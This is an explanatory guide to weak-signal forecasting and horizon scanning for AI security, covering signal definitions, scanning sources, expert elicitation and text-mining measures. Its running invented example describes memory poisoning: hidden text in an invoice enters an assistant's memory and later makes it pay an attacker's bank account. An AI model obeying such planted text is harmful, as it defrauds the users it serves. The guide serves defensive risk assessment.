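# Weak-signal forecasting for AI security: how analysts rate signal strength and confidence in early findings

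## What a weak signal is and what a scan produces

Weak-signal forecasting means looking for early, ambiguous evidence that something important may be changing and judging where it may lead before the evidence is complete. It grew out of corporate planning in the 1970s, and government foresight offices now use it as well. In AI security, analysts apply it to new kinds of attack, usually with little evidence, such as a single paper, laboratory demonstration, or incident report. They produce a dated list of findings, each with a rating of the evidence, a probability, and a statement of how much to trust that probability.

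In an invented example of what such an analyst faces, a university group tests an AI assistant that reads a company's mail and remembers things between sessions. The group sends an invoice containing a line of hidden text, which the assistant stores in its memory as if the user had asked it to. A week later, in an unrelated session, the assistant puts the attacker's bank details on a payment. The group publishes the finding in a single paper that covers only this product.

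A security officer who reads the paper will want to know whether the effect is real or an accident of the test, whether anyone will actually steal money this way, and how sure the analyst is. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The effect could be real and criminals could still ignore it because they have easier ways to steal. Two analysts could both put the chance of a theft at 30%, one after years of watching similar frauds and the other on little more than a guess.

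### Attacks on AI systems and attacks with them

An AI security concern is a possible attack on an AI system or a possible attack that uses one. The invoice is an attack on an AI system because the attacker subverts the assistant. A fraudster who clones a finance director's voice and phones the accounts department to order a transfer is using AI to carry out an attack. The cloning software works as intended, and the fraudster deceives the person who answers the phone. Some attacks are both. For example, an attacker could set an AI agent to write thousands of hidden lines and try them on other companies' assistants.

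What counts as evidence depends on whether AI is the target of an attack or a tool for crime. Researchers can attack an AI system themselves, so concerns about these systems often first appear in a paper with a test that others can repeat. When criminals use AI as a tool, the crime itself may be old, and it is unclear what AI added. For example, people impersonated others on the phone long before voice cloning, and an investigator may never learn which tool a caller used.

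### Signals, scans, trends and wild cards

Igor Ansoff, the management theorist who brought weak signals into strategic planning, described them in 1982 as warnings, events and developments "still too incomplete to permit an accurate estimation of their impact". *Module 3*, a training text from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, defines them instead as developments that people perceive as having a low or unknown probability and a potentially high disruptive impact. A weak signal may be based on only one or two incidents, and people who hear of it tend to discount it because it does not fit existing plans.

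The Canadian definition is very close to that of a wild card, which most futurists define as a surprising event with low probability and very high impact. Hiltunen (2010), in *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning*, argues for keeping the two concepts separate. A weak signal is a small clue that exists today, whereas a wild card is the sudden event itself. Of 15 examples that other writers had called wild cards, Hiltunen judged seven to be gradual changes, including the move from horse to car, and four to be possibly either. The remaining four were wild cards: a hurricane destroying a town, an asteroid strike, a stock market crash and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

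This distinction matters to anyone who has to put numbers on a finding, because probability applies to the event and the amount of evidence to the clue. The invoice paper exists, but a wave of thefts may be improbable. A definition that calls the *signal* improbable can lead an analyst to confuse the two when rating them.

A trend is a change with enough observations behind it to show a direction. If confirmed thefts through AI assistants rose for six quarters running, that would be a trend, and an analyst could extrapolate from it. A weak signal doesn't yet have enough observations for that.

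A horizon scan is an organised search for weak signals, which the scanners then sort and rate. The European Commission's wider definition, reproduced in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020), also includes trends, wild cards, persistent problems and ideas at the margins of current thinking. The search may be open or confined to one field, and the scanners filter what they find by set criteria. Cuhls distinguishes scanning from foresight, the structured debate about what the findings mean and which futures people want.

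The output of a scan varies widely. In a Romanian programme, one of 27 cases that Cuhls reviewed, 17 master's students sorted through 17,000 news items a month and accepted about 2% as weak signals, and the team published the top 30. Policy Horizons Canada merges related signals into one-page "insights", each describing a change and why it could be significant. Cuhls says that such output stays vague and that decision-makers cannot use it until somebody turns it into intelligence for a particular client. Rating each finding is a large part of that work.

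### Acting before the information is complete

Ansoff's *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) starts from the oil crisis, which caught large firms unprepared even though most of them had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed earlier surprises on the lack of such systems. Ansoff attributed the problem to the information that planning requires. A firm that waits until it knows enough for a proper plan will keep being surprised, but if it starts earlier, its information will be too vague to plan with.

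Ansoff's solution was for firms to respond in stages. In his scheme, knowledge of a threat grows through five levels, and a firm can do something useful at each. His example was the transistor. In the 1930s people in electronics had only a sense of turbulence. By the 1940s they knew its source, the conduction of electricity in solids. The threat became concrete with the prototype transistor at Bell Laboratories. Companies such as Texas Instruments then responded by developing manufacturing methods and markets. At the last level, a firm can forecast how such responses will turn out.

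In papers from 1982 and 1985, Ansoff related these levels to six grades of response. The mildest is to watch the environment. The firm then assesses its own strengths, reduces its outside exposure, makes itself more flexible internally, draws up capability plans and, finally, draws up action plans. A firm that knows less should choose a response that is cheaper and easier to reverse.

The invoice finding is at about the third level, since there is a working demonstration but no settled defence. A company that followed Ansoff would act on the paper but keep its assistants. It might list which of them can make payments, cap the amounts, and have a person approve any change of bank details. *Preparation Not Prediction* (2026), an appraisal of Ansoff's legacy, describes his emphasis as being on readiness to detect and respond to change rather than on predicting the future. An analyst who also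 attaches a probability is trying to predict as well as prepare.

There is little evidence on how well these methods work. Hiltunen finds the matrix hard to use because a signal's strength is difficult to judge, and points out that Ansoff gave no example of the system in practice. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025) reviewed 116 papers on the subject and found no study that had followed organisations over time to see whether those that looked for weak signals did better. The case for graded response therefore rests mostly on its logic, for example that a payment cap does little harm if the signal turns out to be false.

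### What makes a signal weak

In 1997 the consultant Brian Coffman listed the features of a weak signal, and later writers still repeat the list. Coffman describes a weak signal as an idea or trend that will affect an organisation or its surroundings. It is new and surprising to whoever receives it, and hard to pick out from the noise. It is a threat or an opportunity, and people who "know" often scoff at it. It usually takes a long time to become mainstream, which also makes it a chance to learn and grow.

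This describes well how early evidence feels, but it is a weak test because two of the features are visible only afterwards. Nobody reading the invoice paper this week can know that the attack *will* affect the business or that it will mature at all. Scoffing from experts doesn't help identify a signal either, since they also scoff at many ideas that are wrong. Venugopal similarly criticizes research on detecting signals because most of it uses past cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew, which makes clues easier to see. Venugopal also reports an objection from complexity science that a complex system can be disrupted without any trigger. If that is right, some surprises will arrive with no signal before them, and a scan that finds nothing is poor evidence of safety.

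Hiltunen's own proposal began with a newspaper story. Twelve shops of the clothing chain H&M, about 1% of the total, had begun selling second-hand clothes. This looked like a weak signal, except that it took up a quarter of a page in a newspaper that every fifth Finn read daily. How could something so visible be weak? Hiltunen's answer, adapted from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, was to split the notion into three dimensions:

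- The *signal* is the number and visibility of reports.
- The *issue* is what is actually happening, counted for example in events.
- The *interpretation* is how well the receiver understands what it could mean for the future.

The H&M story scored fairly high on signal but low on issue and interpretation, so it was still weak overall. Hiltunen says the model was never meant to give an exact measurement. It is useful because it separates publicity from events. If fifty news sites cover the invoice paper, the signal grows enormously, but the issue is still one test by one group. Hiltunen and the futurist Osmo Kuusi also distinguish primary signals, which come from the development itself, from secondary signals, which people create when they write about it. The fifty articles are all secondary, so an analyst who counted them as fifty pieces of evidence would be counting the same test fifty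 times.

Researchers still disagree about whether a signal is weak in itself or only weak to a particular observer. Most members of a panel of Finnish futurists surveyed in 2000 rejected the idea that a weak signal exists independently of its interpreter. Other researchers work as if signals exist in the environment regardless of who observes them. *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning and Weak Signal Analysis* (Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier, 2022) analysed 21,590 publications on hypersonic flight and treated a term as a weak signal if it was still rare but its use was growing fast. This calculation does not depend on the observer, although experts checked the resulting terms. Hiltunen takes a middle position, in which the signal and the issue are objective and only interpretation depends on the person.

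Van Veen and Ortt (2021), of Delft University of Technology, made the most thorough attempt to define weak signals. In *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, they collected 68 definitions and broke them down into 30 keywords. There was little agreement, with 23 of the keywords appearing in a tenth of the definitions or fewer. Combining the most common keywords gave "an emerging phenomenon with significant impact", which describes a strong signal just as well. So they used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar items, and concluded that a signal is weak when it is "distant to the perceiver's frame of reference".

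On this view, the internet of the 1980s was a strong signal to its inventors and a weak one to the general public. Distance also explains why capable people dismiss signals. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, dismissed the iPhone at its launch as too expensive and inconvenient, unaware of the subscription model that would spread it. A signal can even become weaker as someone works on it, when familiar pieces combine into an unfamiliar pattern. Van Veen and Ortt think researchers could measure distance with methods from psychology, but leave that for future work.

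Distance explains why people overlook signals, but it does not help with the security officer's first question, because a hoax about AI assistants may be as far from the officer's frame of reference as a genuine attack. Distance also depends on the reader. The invoice paper will surprise a hospital's finance director and an engineer who has studied assistant memory for a year to very different degrees, but the number of groups that have reproduced the result is the same for both. A rating meant for other people to use should measure something that does not change with the reader. In this sense, signal strength is the amount of evidence that a reported development is real and growing. Distance is still worth knowing, mainly because it indicates how much explanation the finding will need.

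### One entry in full

Here is how the invoice finding might look in a signal register, the dated record that a scan feeds. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Hidden text in an invoice entered an AI assistant's memory and changed the bank details on a payment a week later | What someone reports to have happened |
| Source | One paper by a university group, which tested one product and released its code; no outside group has repeated the test | Who reports it, and whether others can check |
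| Strength | Low: shown in a test, with no known criminal use | How much evidence there is that the attack is real and growing |
| Likelihood | Unlikely (about 30%) that a company, court or national cyber agency publicly confirms a theft by this method by December 31, 2027 | The chance that a stated event happens by a stated date |
| Confidence | Low: nobody has counted comparable thefts, and the vendor could close the gap with one update | How sound and stable the basis for the 30% is |
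| Date | December 5, 2026; review due March 5, 2027 | What the analyst could have known, and when the rating goes stale |

The ratings can change separately. If a second group repeated the test on four other assistants, strength would rise at once. Likelihood might hardly change, or might fall if vendors responded to the news by requiring approval for every new payee. The likelihood entry refers to a publicly confirmed theft because an unreported one could not show whether the analyst was right.

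## Gathering signals and narrowing the list

In the example, the security officer received the invoice paper without searching for it. Usually someone has to find such a paper among thousands of others and discard nearly everything else the search returns, and a finding lost at this stage is never rated.

### The question, the horizon and the user

A scanning team first decides what it wants to know, how far ahead to look and who will use the answer. "What are the emerging AI threats?" is a poor question because it gives the team no reason to reject anything. A company's security officer might instead ask how an outsider could, before the end of 2028, make one of the company's AI assistants move money or send out files. The team can then exclude a paper on attack drones, even if it is alarming.

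Who will use the findings matters because people can act only on what they control. The officer's company can cap payments or disconnect an assistant. A national cyber agency can't do that for every firm, but it can warn all of them, so it would want findings that apply to many products.

How far ahead the team is looking affects which sources it should use. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the sources used by the NIHR Innovation Observatory, a British centre that scans for new medical technology. For ideas at their earliest stage, its analysts read patents, news, press releases and calls for research funding. For technologies close to approval, they can use regulatory documents and peer-reviewed studies. By the same logic, an AI security team looking three months ahead would rely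 mostly on reports of flaws and attacks, while one looking three years ahead would also need research papers.

Software can look up how other organisations have set up their scans, but it can't do much more to help set priorities. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) assessed what AI could contribute to each stage of a scan. They found the least scope for AI at this step, because it involves weighing values and interests against each other.

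### Where to look

Five kinds of source cover most of what an AI security team can read without special access.

| Source | What it shows early | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review | Attacks that work in a test | Whether any criminal has a use for them |
| Incident databases, which editors compile largely from news reports | Harm outside the laboratory | Incidents that victims kept quiet |
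| Vulnerability reports | A flaw in a named product, often with the vendor's response | Weaknesses common to all models, which no single patch removes |
| System cards, in which AI companies describe how they tested a new model | What a model can do, and how it fails, around the time of release | Tests that the company did not run or did not publish |
| Threat reports from AI companies and security firms | What attackers are doing now | Attackers whom nobody caught |

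A team that reads only preprints will end up with a list of what interests researchers. If it also reads the other sources, it may learn that the vendor has accepted the invoice flaw, or that a security firm has caught someone exploiting it.

Official sources are often late. Miles and colleagues point out that the earliest reports of COVID-19 came from individual doctors in Wuhan, while the authorities were not acknowledging the problem. In 2018, a team at the UK Health Security Agency spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred internet sources, including local newspapers and social media, for rumours of disease. The equivalent for AI security would be developers' forums and the public bug trackers of software projects, where people complain about odd behaviour before anyone calls it an attack.

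People can also send in signals, provided that it takes them little effort. A European project on emerging science and technology set up a wiki and invited outsiders to write articles about new issues. *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning* (Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues, 2012) reports that the wiki was a disappointment. Most contributors did not want to write up something that others had already described, and sent links instead. A team that asks its colleagues for a link and one sentence will probably get more contributions.

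### Open exploration and guided search

Amanatidou and colleagues tried two ways of searching in that project. In exploratory scanning, the team starts without a list of issues. It sets a loose search profile, such as the name of the field together with words like "breakthrough" or "crisis", and collects widely. Experts then pick out the items that might matter, and the team groups these into possible issues. Issue-centred scanning starts from documents that contain a complete story about a future development and its impact. The team identifies the events that would have to happen along the way in each story, and searches for evidence that they are or are not happening. Amanatidou and colleagues compare exploratory scanning to generating hypotheses and issue-centred scanning to evaluating them.

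A team can also write the stories itself. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, propose that planners draft several scenarios, work out what would already be visible if each were coming true, and then scan for those traces. For the invoice attack, in one scenario, theft through AI assistants might become routine. Early traces could include hidden-text kits for sale on criminal forums, or insurers excluding such losses from their policies. Rowe and colleagues also want favourable scenarios. A favourable one here might be that vendors stop assistants from storing instructions found in documents, and the trace would be a change in the products' release notes.

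The main criticism of open exploration is that it overloads an organisation with information. Rowe and colleagues review this criticism, along with claims that people see patterns in noise and keep whatever supports their existing beliefs. Guided search, by contrast, can be too narrow, because managers may wait for the events they have imagined, which tend to resemble their recent experiences. For example, a team that had just suffered a voice-cloning fraud would probably write many scenarios about cloned voices.

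Open exploration therefore suits a first look at an unfamiliar field, or a yearly search for anything missing from the current list, when people have time to read a lot of material that yields nothing useful. Guided search suits a small team that reports monthly to decision-makers. Amanatidou and colleagues treat the two as complementary, and an open scan can supply the issues for a guided one.

### Removing duplicates and cutting the list

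The same article often turns up under several search terms, and a program can remove the copies by comparing titles and web addresses. Grouping different documents that describe one event is harder. The invoice finding might appear as a preprint, a conference talk, a vendor's notice and forty news stories. The team should file these under one entry but keep the link to each, since the vendor's notice may contain a fact that the preprint lacks. If a second research group repeats the test, that is new evidence and needs its own entry, even if the two papers have almost the same title.

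The remaining material is still far too much for anyone to rate carefully. As an invented example, suppose a quarterly search returns 1,400 items. Removing duplicates might leave 900, which describe 300 distinct findings. Perhaps 40 of these are relevant to the question, and a dozen are worth an expert panel's time.

In the European project, experts narrowed the list using four criteria: how plausible the item was, including how far they trusted its source; how large the impact could be; whether it was new, meaning that no policy yet dealt with it; and how strongly it pointed to the issue behind it. They applied these criteria to the possible issue rather than the single item, which is sensible because a routine bug report can be the first sign of a serious problem.

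The team should also write down why it rejected each finding. An attack that looked far-fetched in March may be supported by another test in September, and without a record the team might not notice that this is the second test to support it.

### Ansoff's filters

Ansoff thought a signal had to pass three filters before an organisation would act on it. The *surveillance filter* is the set of methods people use to gather information. A team that reads only English-language preprints will miss a fraud that first appears on a Brazilian banking forum. The *mentality filter* is the set of beliefs people use to judge that information. An engineer who is sure that an assistant obeys only its user will blame the invoice result on a badly designed test. A signal that passes both can still be stopped by the *power filter*, which is managers ignoring or delaying a signal because they would lose importance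 if it were true. The head of the product with the memory feature, for example, has an obvious reason to delay by asking for more research.

Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, tried to open these filters at an international energy company in the spring of 2004. They invited 170 managers and senior experts from all parts of the business, and 130 of them submitted 342 observations through an anonymous web tool. Half the groups answered an open question about anything that might challenge the company's strategy, and the others answered a narrower one about new opportunities. The narrow question produced about 27% fewer signals, but their variety was similar. The three largest categories held 53% of the signals from the open question, 3.5 percentage points less than with the narrow one.

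How people worked on the signals afterwards seems to have mattered more. Members of one group wrote scenarios separately, online, and each scenario touched on 8.7 issues on average. Another group met for two workshops and finished with four descriptions, all about production, which averaged four issues each after members deleted the parts that did not fit. The comparison covers a single company, and Ilmola and Kuusi had to drop a fourth group from it because the company changed that group's task. They measured how varied the ideas were but did not check whether any of them came true.

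Their tool is still worth copying. Wide participation was meant to open the surveillance filter, and anonymity was meant to open the power filter. Each participant then saw 30 to 40 randomly chosen signals and placed the more relevant ones closer to the centre of the screen, without having to give reasons. An ordinary ranking would keep the signals with the highest average relevance, but at this company those described its existing strategy. So Ilmola and Kuusi made a second list of signals with low average relevance and high disagreement, where a few people had seen something most of their colleagues had not, and gave it to the groups to work on.

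### What machine search adds and misses

Schmidt and colleagues built one program that collects news for a scan and another that sorts the results. The collecting program sends a list of queries to Google News, takes up to 100 results for each, merges duplicates, and logs what every query found. Analysts had previously copied by hand only the articles they judged relevant, so nobody could later check what they had passed over. The program also moves an article up the list if several queries found it. That is a reasonable reading order, but it reflects how well the article fits the queries and doesn't measure the strength of the evidence.

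The sorting program needs a few items an analyst has marked as relevant. It converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning and puts the texts most similar to the marked ones at the top. The analyst reads these and marks the relevant ones, and the program sorts again. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on past health scans, where analysts had already decided what was relevant. The best version could have spared the analysts about 65% of the screening while finding 95% of the relevant items. This saving is theoretical, because in a live scan nobody knows when they have reached 95%. With a cautious statistical rule for when to stop reading, the saving fell to 20%.

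The program failed in some cases, which the averages do not show. It ranked trial records for rare and repurposed medicines no better than a random order, because the records lacked facts that analysts had looked up elsewhere. With the basic version, analysts who read half of the news articles about quantum technology would have found 53% of the relevant ones, about what chance would give. Adding a language model's verdicts raised this to 88%. When Schmidt and colleagues also stopped counting vague articles about distant possibilities as relevant, it rose to 96%.

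Those vague articles caused most of the errors, and they also most resemble weak signals. A program that ranks texts by their similarity to earlier choices will save the most work on developments that are already fairly clear. The tests also treated one analyst's decisions as the right answers, so a program can score well by reproducing that analyst's mentality filter. Schmidt and colleagues suggest plotting how quickly relevant items turn up during the reading. If the curve is no steeper than it would be with the texts in random order, the analyst should read everything. Reading a random sample of the lowest-ranked texts would also be wise.

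Language models can help with the harder kind of duplicate. Miles and colleagues describe how the UK Health Security Agency uses them to read news reports, discard repeated accounts of the same outbreak, and record the disease or symptom, place and date. The reports come from a service that covers news in more than 100 languages, far more than any team could read.

Finding weak signals is harder for AI systems than sorting documents. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 66 early signals that had preceded 25 AI research topics well established by 2024, then tested whether seven AI systems could name those signals using only evidence from before 2024. The best system's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the signals it found, was 10.1%. No system's top ten answers covered more than 18.5% of the signals. Many of the wrong answers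 were in the right area but too broad, or described a neighbouring problem.

These scores probably understate what the systems can do. Two reviewers who had not seen the reference list judged 57% and 49% of a sample of 100 unmatched answers plausible. The list is also based on publication counts, which are an imperfect measure. The top scorer was a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and stronger models have come out since. But the task was easier than a real scan, because the topics that would become important were already known. More searching helped only up to a point. One agent's top ten answers covered 6.6% of the signals with no searches, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searching, and 10.4% with no limit.

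An analyst should not count a chatbot's simulated expert answers as expert opinions. Miles and colleagues asked a chatbot how a panel of 100 experts would answer questions about future pandemics. In its answers, a substantial minority of the imaginary experts chose bacteria as the likely cause, whereas a real panel in Brazil overwhelmingly chose viruses. Miles and colleagues call the chatbot's answers "fabricated data", but they think such a difference can start a useful discussion.

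### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

A panel of experts can then rate the remaining findings. The panel should draw on what every member knows, without letting the most senior or talkative one decide. The Delphi technique, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, addresses this by keeping the experts apart. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes the steps in its guide to horizon scanning. The experts answer a set of questions separately. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and anyone who gave an extreme answer has to defend it. The experts then revise their answers, and the facilitator may repeat the round. The process is meant to help them converge on a better judgement.

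The IDEA protocol, named after the words investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, lets the experts talk to each other and doesn't require them to agree. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe it as follows:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible one and a best guess.
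2. *Discuss.* The experts see how their estimates compare. With a facilitator's help, they find out whether they understood the question in the same way, and they challenge each other's evidence.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second and final set of numbers.
4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

The experts give their lowest and highest values before their best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Hemming and colleagues advise handing out background data only after the first round, because people also anchor on any number they have been shown. When the question is about a quantity instead of a probability, the experts also say how sure they are that the true value lies within their range. A panel can handle 15 to 20 questions in a day. By email, the whole process takes a few weeks, after two weeks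 to four months of preparation.

Suppose five experts use the protocol to estimate the chance that, by December 31, 2027, someone publicly confirms a theft by the invoice method. The invented figures below show each expert's lowest value, best guess and highest value.

| Expert | First estimate (%) | Second estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 – **10** – 20 | 10 – **20** – 30 |
| B | 10 – **20** – 35 | 10 – **20** – 35 |
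| C | 15 – **25** – 40 | 20 – **30** – 40 |
| D | 15 – **30** – 50 | 20 – **35** – 50 |
| E | 50 – **70** – 85 | 25 – **45** – 65 |
| Median | 15 – **25** – 40 | 20 – **30** – 40 |

In the discussion, the group learns that E had counted cases in which the assistant prepares a false payment but a person stops it. After the question is clarified, E lowers the estimate to 45%. A learns that the vendor has postponed its fix and goes up from 10% to 20%. The median best guess, the middle one of the five, moves only from 25% to 30%, but the distance between the highest and lowest shrinks from 60 points to 25. Part of the original gap arose because E had understood the question differently.

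Hemming and colleagues, whose group developed the protocol, cite tests from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. In these tests, adding a discussion made the answers more accurate. Past performance on similar questions also showed which experts were most valuable, whereas an earlier conservation study had found no way to identify reliable experts in advance.

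### Two panels in practice

In May 2023, the UN Environment Programme and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, began a very large Delphi study to find signals that could affect the environment and human wellbeing. Researchers from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, took part. The organisers sent 6,000 invitations, and 790 people in 132 countries responded. Each could describe up to three early signs of change in their own words, with evidence, and together they produced 1,200 distinct entries.

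Three teams of analysts sorted the entries into 29 clusters, and 42 specialists tested these against four scenarios for 2050. This left 280 candidate signals. In the second round, 512 of the original respondents rated each candidate's likelihood on a seven-point scale and its impact on a three-point scale. A signal made the shortlist if it ranked in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood, or if at least five respondents flagged it as a wild card. An expert panel then chose the final 20, aiming for a balance of subjects and regions.

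The final list includes military uses of AI, the effect of AI on human agency, antibiotic resistance and fossil fuel subsidies. Few people would call these weak signals. The World Health Organization had already named antibiotic resistance as one of the ten greatest threats to global health, and the organisers themselves rated fossil fuel subsidies low on novelty. A rule that requires high likelihood favours developments that many respondents already know about. Without the wild-card route, a signal that most people thought improbable could not have made the list, however great its impact.

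University College London ran a much smaller exercise, on AI and crime, over two days in February 2019 and published the results in 2020. The 31 participants were 14 academics, ten people from government, defence and the police, and seven from companies. Working in six groups, they scored possible crimes on the harm to victims, the criminal's gain, how feasible the crime was, and how hard it would be to stop. For each of these, a group arranged sticky notes representing the crimes on a grid of 16 squares, with one square at either end and four in the middle. This prevented groups from rating every crime as severe, but the scores could only compare crimes with each other, so a high position on the grid does not mean a high probability.

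The organisers averaged the positions across groups, put the four scales on a common footing, and combined them:

severity = the smaller of (feasibility + difficulty of stopping it) and (harm + gain)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for how much it matters. Suppose that a crime scores 3.0 for harm and gain together but −0.5 for feasibility and difficulty of stopping it. Its severity is −0.5. Simply adding all four scores would give 2.5 and put it near the top, although criminals could hardly carry it out. The organisers counted 18 categories of crime, though their published descriptions run to 20. Six came out highest:

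- faked audio and video of real people
- driverless vehicles as weapons
- tailored phishing
- disruption of systems that AI controls
- large-scale blackmail
- fake news written by AI

The participants ranked faked audio and video first overall, which has held up well. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after fraudsters faked the employee's senior colleagues on a video call. A case that the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2025 partly matches the blackmail that participants considered. A criminal had used Anthropic's model Claude to break into systems, steal data and draft ransom demands, targeting at least 17 organisations. The participants had thought such blackmail fairly hard to carry out because it needs several techniques at once. They had also put automated cyberattacks only in the middle group, partly because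 they doubted they were feasible.

The evidence on the other top items is thinner. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns using its models, but none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result of using them. Criminals also use language models for phishing, but nobody has a good count because victims can seldom tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. The ranking looks worst on driverless vehicles. Terrorists appear to have used only vehicles they drive themselves, as in New Orleans on January 1, 2025. The crime came out among the top six even though the participants had noted that existing barriers and traffic restrictions would also work against driverless vehicles.

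### When one panellist knows more

Both panels reduced many opinions to one score per item. The London organisers had too little data to study the differences between the six groups in detail, and published only a rough measure of spread next to the averages. In the global survey, the organisers treated a rating as settled once at least half of the respondents were within one point of the median. Readers can't tell from either measure whether respondents with outlying ratings had good reasons for them.

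In another version of the five-expert example, E has not misunderstood anything. E investigates break-ins for a living and has seen two thefts by the invoice method, but a contract forbids E to discuss them. E stays at 70%, and the others keep their first-round estimates. The median is 25%, and would be the same if E had said 26% or 99%, because it depends only on the middle value. The mean is a little more sensitive: it is 31%, and would be 37% if E had said 99%. But it gives E's estimate only a fifth of the weight, even though the other four experts are all missing the same fact. Averaging works well when experts make different mistakes, since these tend to cancel out, but it can't correct a gap in knowledge that most of the panel shares.

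Delphi's rule that outliers must defend their estimates may bring out such knowledge. But the four experts between 10% and 30% never have to explain why they agree, and E may find it easier to move towards their estimates than to argue without being able to give details. CSER's remedy for groupthink is to secretly ask some participants to criticise any consensus that is forming. This can expose a weak argument, but it won't bring out the two thefts, because the critics don't know about them. Giving more weight to experts with a good record would help, but there is usually no such record for a new kind of attack.

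Most outliers have no secret knowledge, and some are wrong, so the panel should not give way to them either. The facilitator can ask E what the others could check for themselves, such as whether insurers have begun to ask about AI assistants in claims forms, and ask the majority what they would expect to see if E were right. Whatever they answer, the signal register should show the range and the source of any outlying estimate along with the median. An entry might read: "25%, range 10–70%; the highest estimate comes from an investigator of break-ins who cannot give details." The security officer can then call that investigator before deciding that the risk can wait.

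## Rating the strength of a signal

Two analysts can both call the invoice finding "strong" and mean different things. One may mean *spread*, because more and more papers mention attacks on assistants' memory. The other may mean *evidential support*, because she thinks the university group ran a careful test. A manager who hears the word may think of the attack's *potential impact*, such as an emptied bank account.

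Adding these up into one score hides which of them is meant. Suppose a team rates each from 1 to 5.

| Invented finding | Spread | Support | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A viral video in which a chatbot seems to empty a bank account | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| A bug, confirmed by four laboratories, that makes assistants reveal their time zone | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| The invoice attack | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

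The three findings have equal totals but need different responses. The security officer should check whether the video is genuine and cap payments because of the invoice paper, but can leave the time-zone bug to the vendor. Weighting the columns would change the totals without solving this problem. Signal strength is the evidence that a development is real and growing, so it covers support and spread. Impact is separate, because a devastating attack may have almost no evidence behind it.

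### Measuring spread by counting words

In 2012 Janghyeok Yoon, a researcher in South Korea, proposed a way to calculate two of Hiltunen's three dimensions from text. The *degree of visibility* stands for the signal and depends on how often a term occurs. The *degree of diffusion* stands for the issue and depends on how many documents contain the term. For a term in period *j*:

visibility = (TF ÷ N) × (1 − w × (n − j))

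diffusion = (DF ÷ N) × (1 − w × (n − j))

TF is the number of times the term occurs in that period, DF is the number of documents that contain it, and N is the total number of documents in the period. The second bracket gives recent periods more weight. In it, *n* is the number of periods and *w* is the time weight. In their hypersonics study, Ebadi and colleagues used a time weight of 0.05 over 12 periods, so the oldest period counted 45% as much as the newest.

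The analyst then draws two maps, one for each measure, with average frequency along the bottom and growth up the side. The median on each axis divides a map into four:

- *Weak signals* are rare and growing fast.
- *Strong signals* are common and growing fast.
- *Latent signals* are rare and growing slowly, if at all.
- *Well-known but not strong* signals are common and growing slowly, if at all.

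Ebadi and colleagues counted a term as a weak signal only if it fell in that quarter of both maps. *Identifying entrepreneurial discovery processes with weak and strong technology signals* applies the same formulas to patent abstracts.

Suppose an analyst searches the preprint server arXiv for "memory poisoning", the kind of attack in the invoice paper. arXiv reported in October 2026 that its monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In the table below, the two earlier totals are estimates that fit this growth, and the counts for the term are invented.

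| Month | All new papers | Papers with the term | Uses of the term | Time weighting | Diffusion per 10,000 papers | Visibility per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20,200 | 10 | 30 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| September 2025 | 28,500 | 19 | 68 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 36 | 150 | 1.00 | 8.9 | 37.2 |

The diffusion of "memory poisoning" grows by about 41% a year and its visibility by about 67%. If the median term in the collection occurs 200 times in 60 papers a month and grows by 10% a year on both measures, "memory poisoning" is a weak signal on both maps.

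The time weight multiplies the growth of every term by the same factor, so it can't move a term across the median as long as all terms cover the same months. It would matter with a fixed cut-off, because a term with a constant share of the literature would appear here to grow by 5% a year. A badly chosen weight can also produce meaningless scores. According to *Application of Social Big Data to Identify Trends of School Bullying Forms*, earlier researchers usually set it at 0.5. At that value, a period two steps before the last is multiplied by zero, and anything older gets a negative score.

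### Correcting for the growth of the literature

The number of papers on memory poisoning rose from 10 to 36 in two years, or 90% a year. Much of this increase came from the growth of arXiv, so the term's share of all papers grew by only 34% a year. (The time weight accounts for the difference from 41%.) If the number of papers using the word "firewall" had doubled from 200 to 400 over the same period, the word's share would not have changed.

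Yoon's formulas include this correction because they divide by N, but the analyst still has to choose the right N. If AI security papers went from 400 to 1,440 a month, then memory poisoning made up 2.5% of them at both dates, so it is growing only as fast as the field. A team deciding whether AI security deserves more staff should divide by all papers, while a team choosing between attacks should divide by AI security papers.

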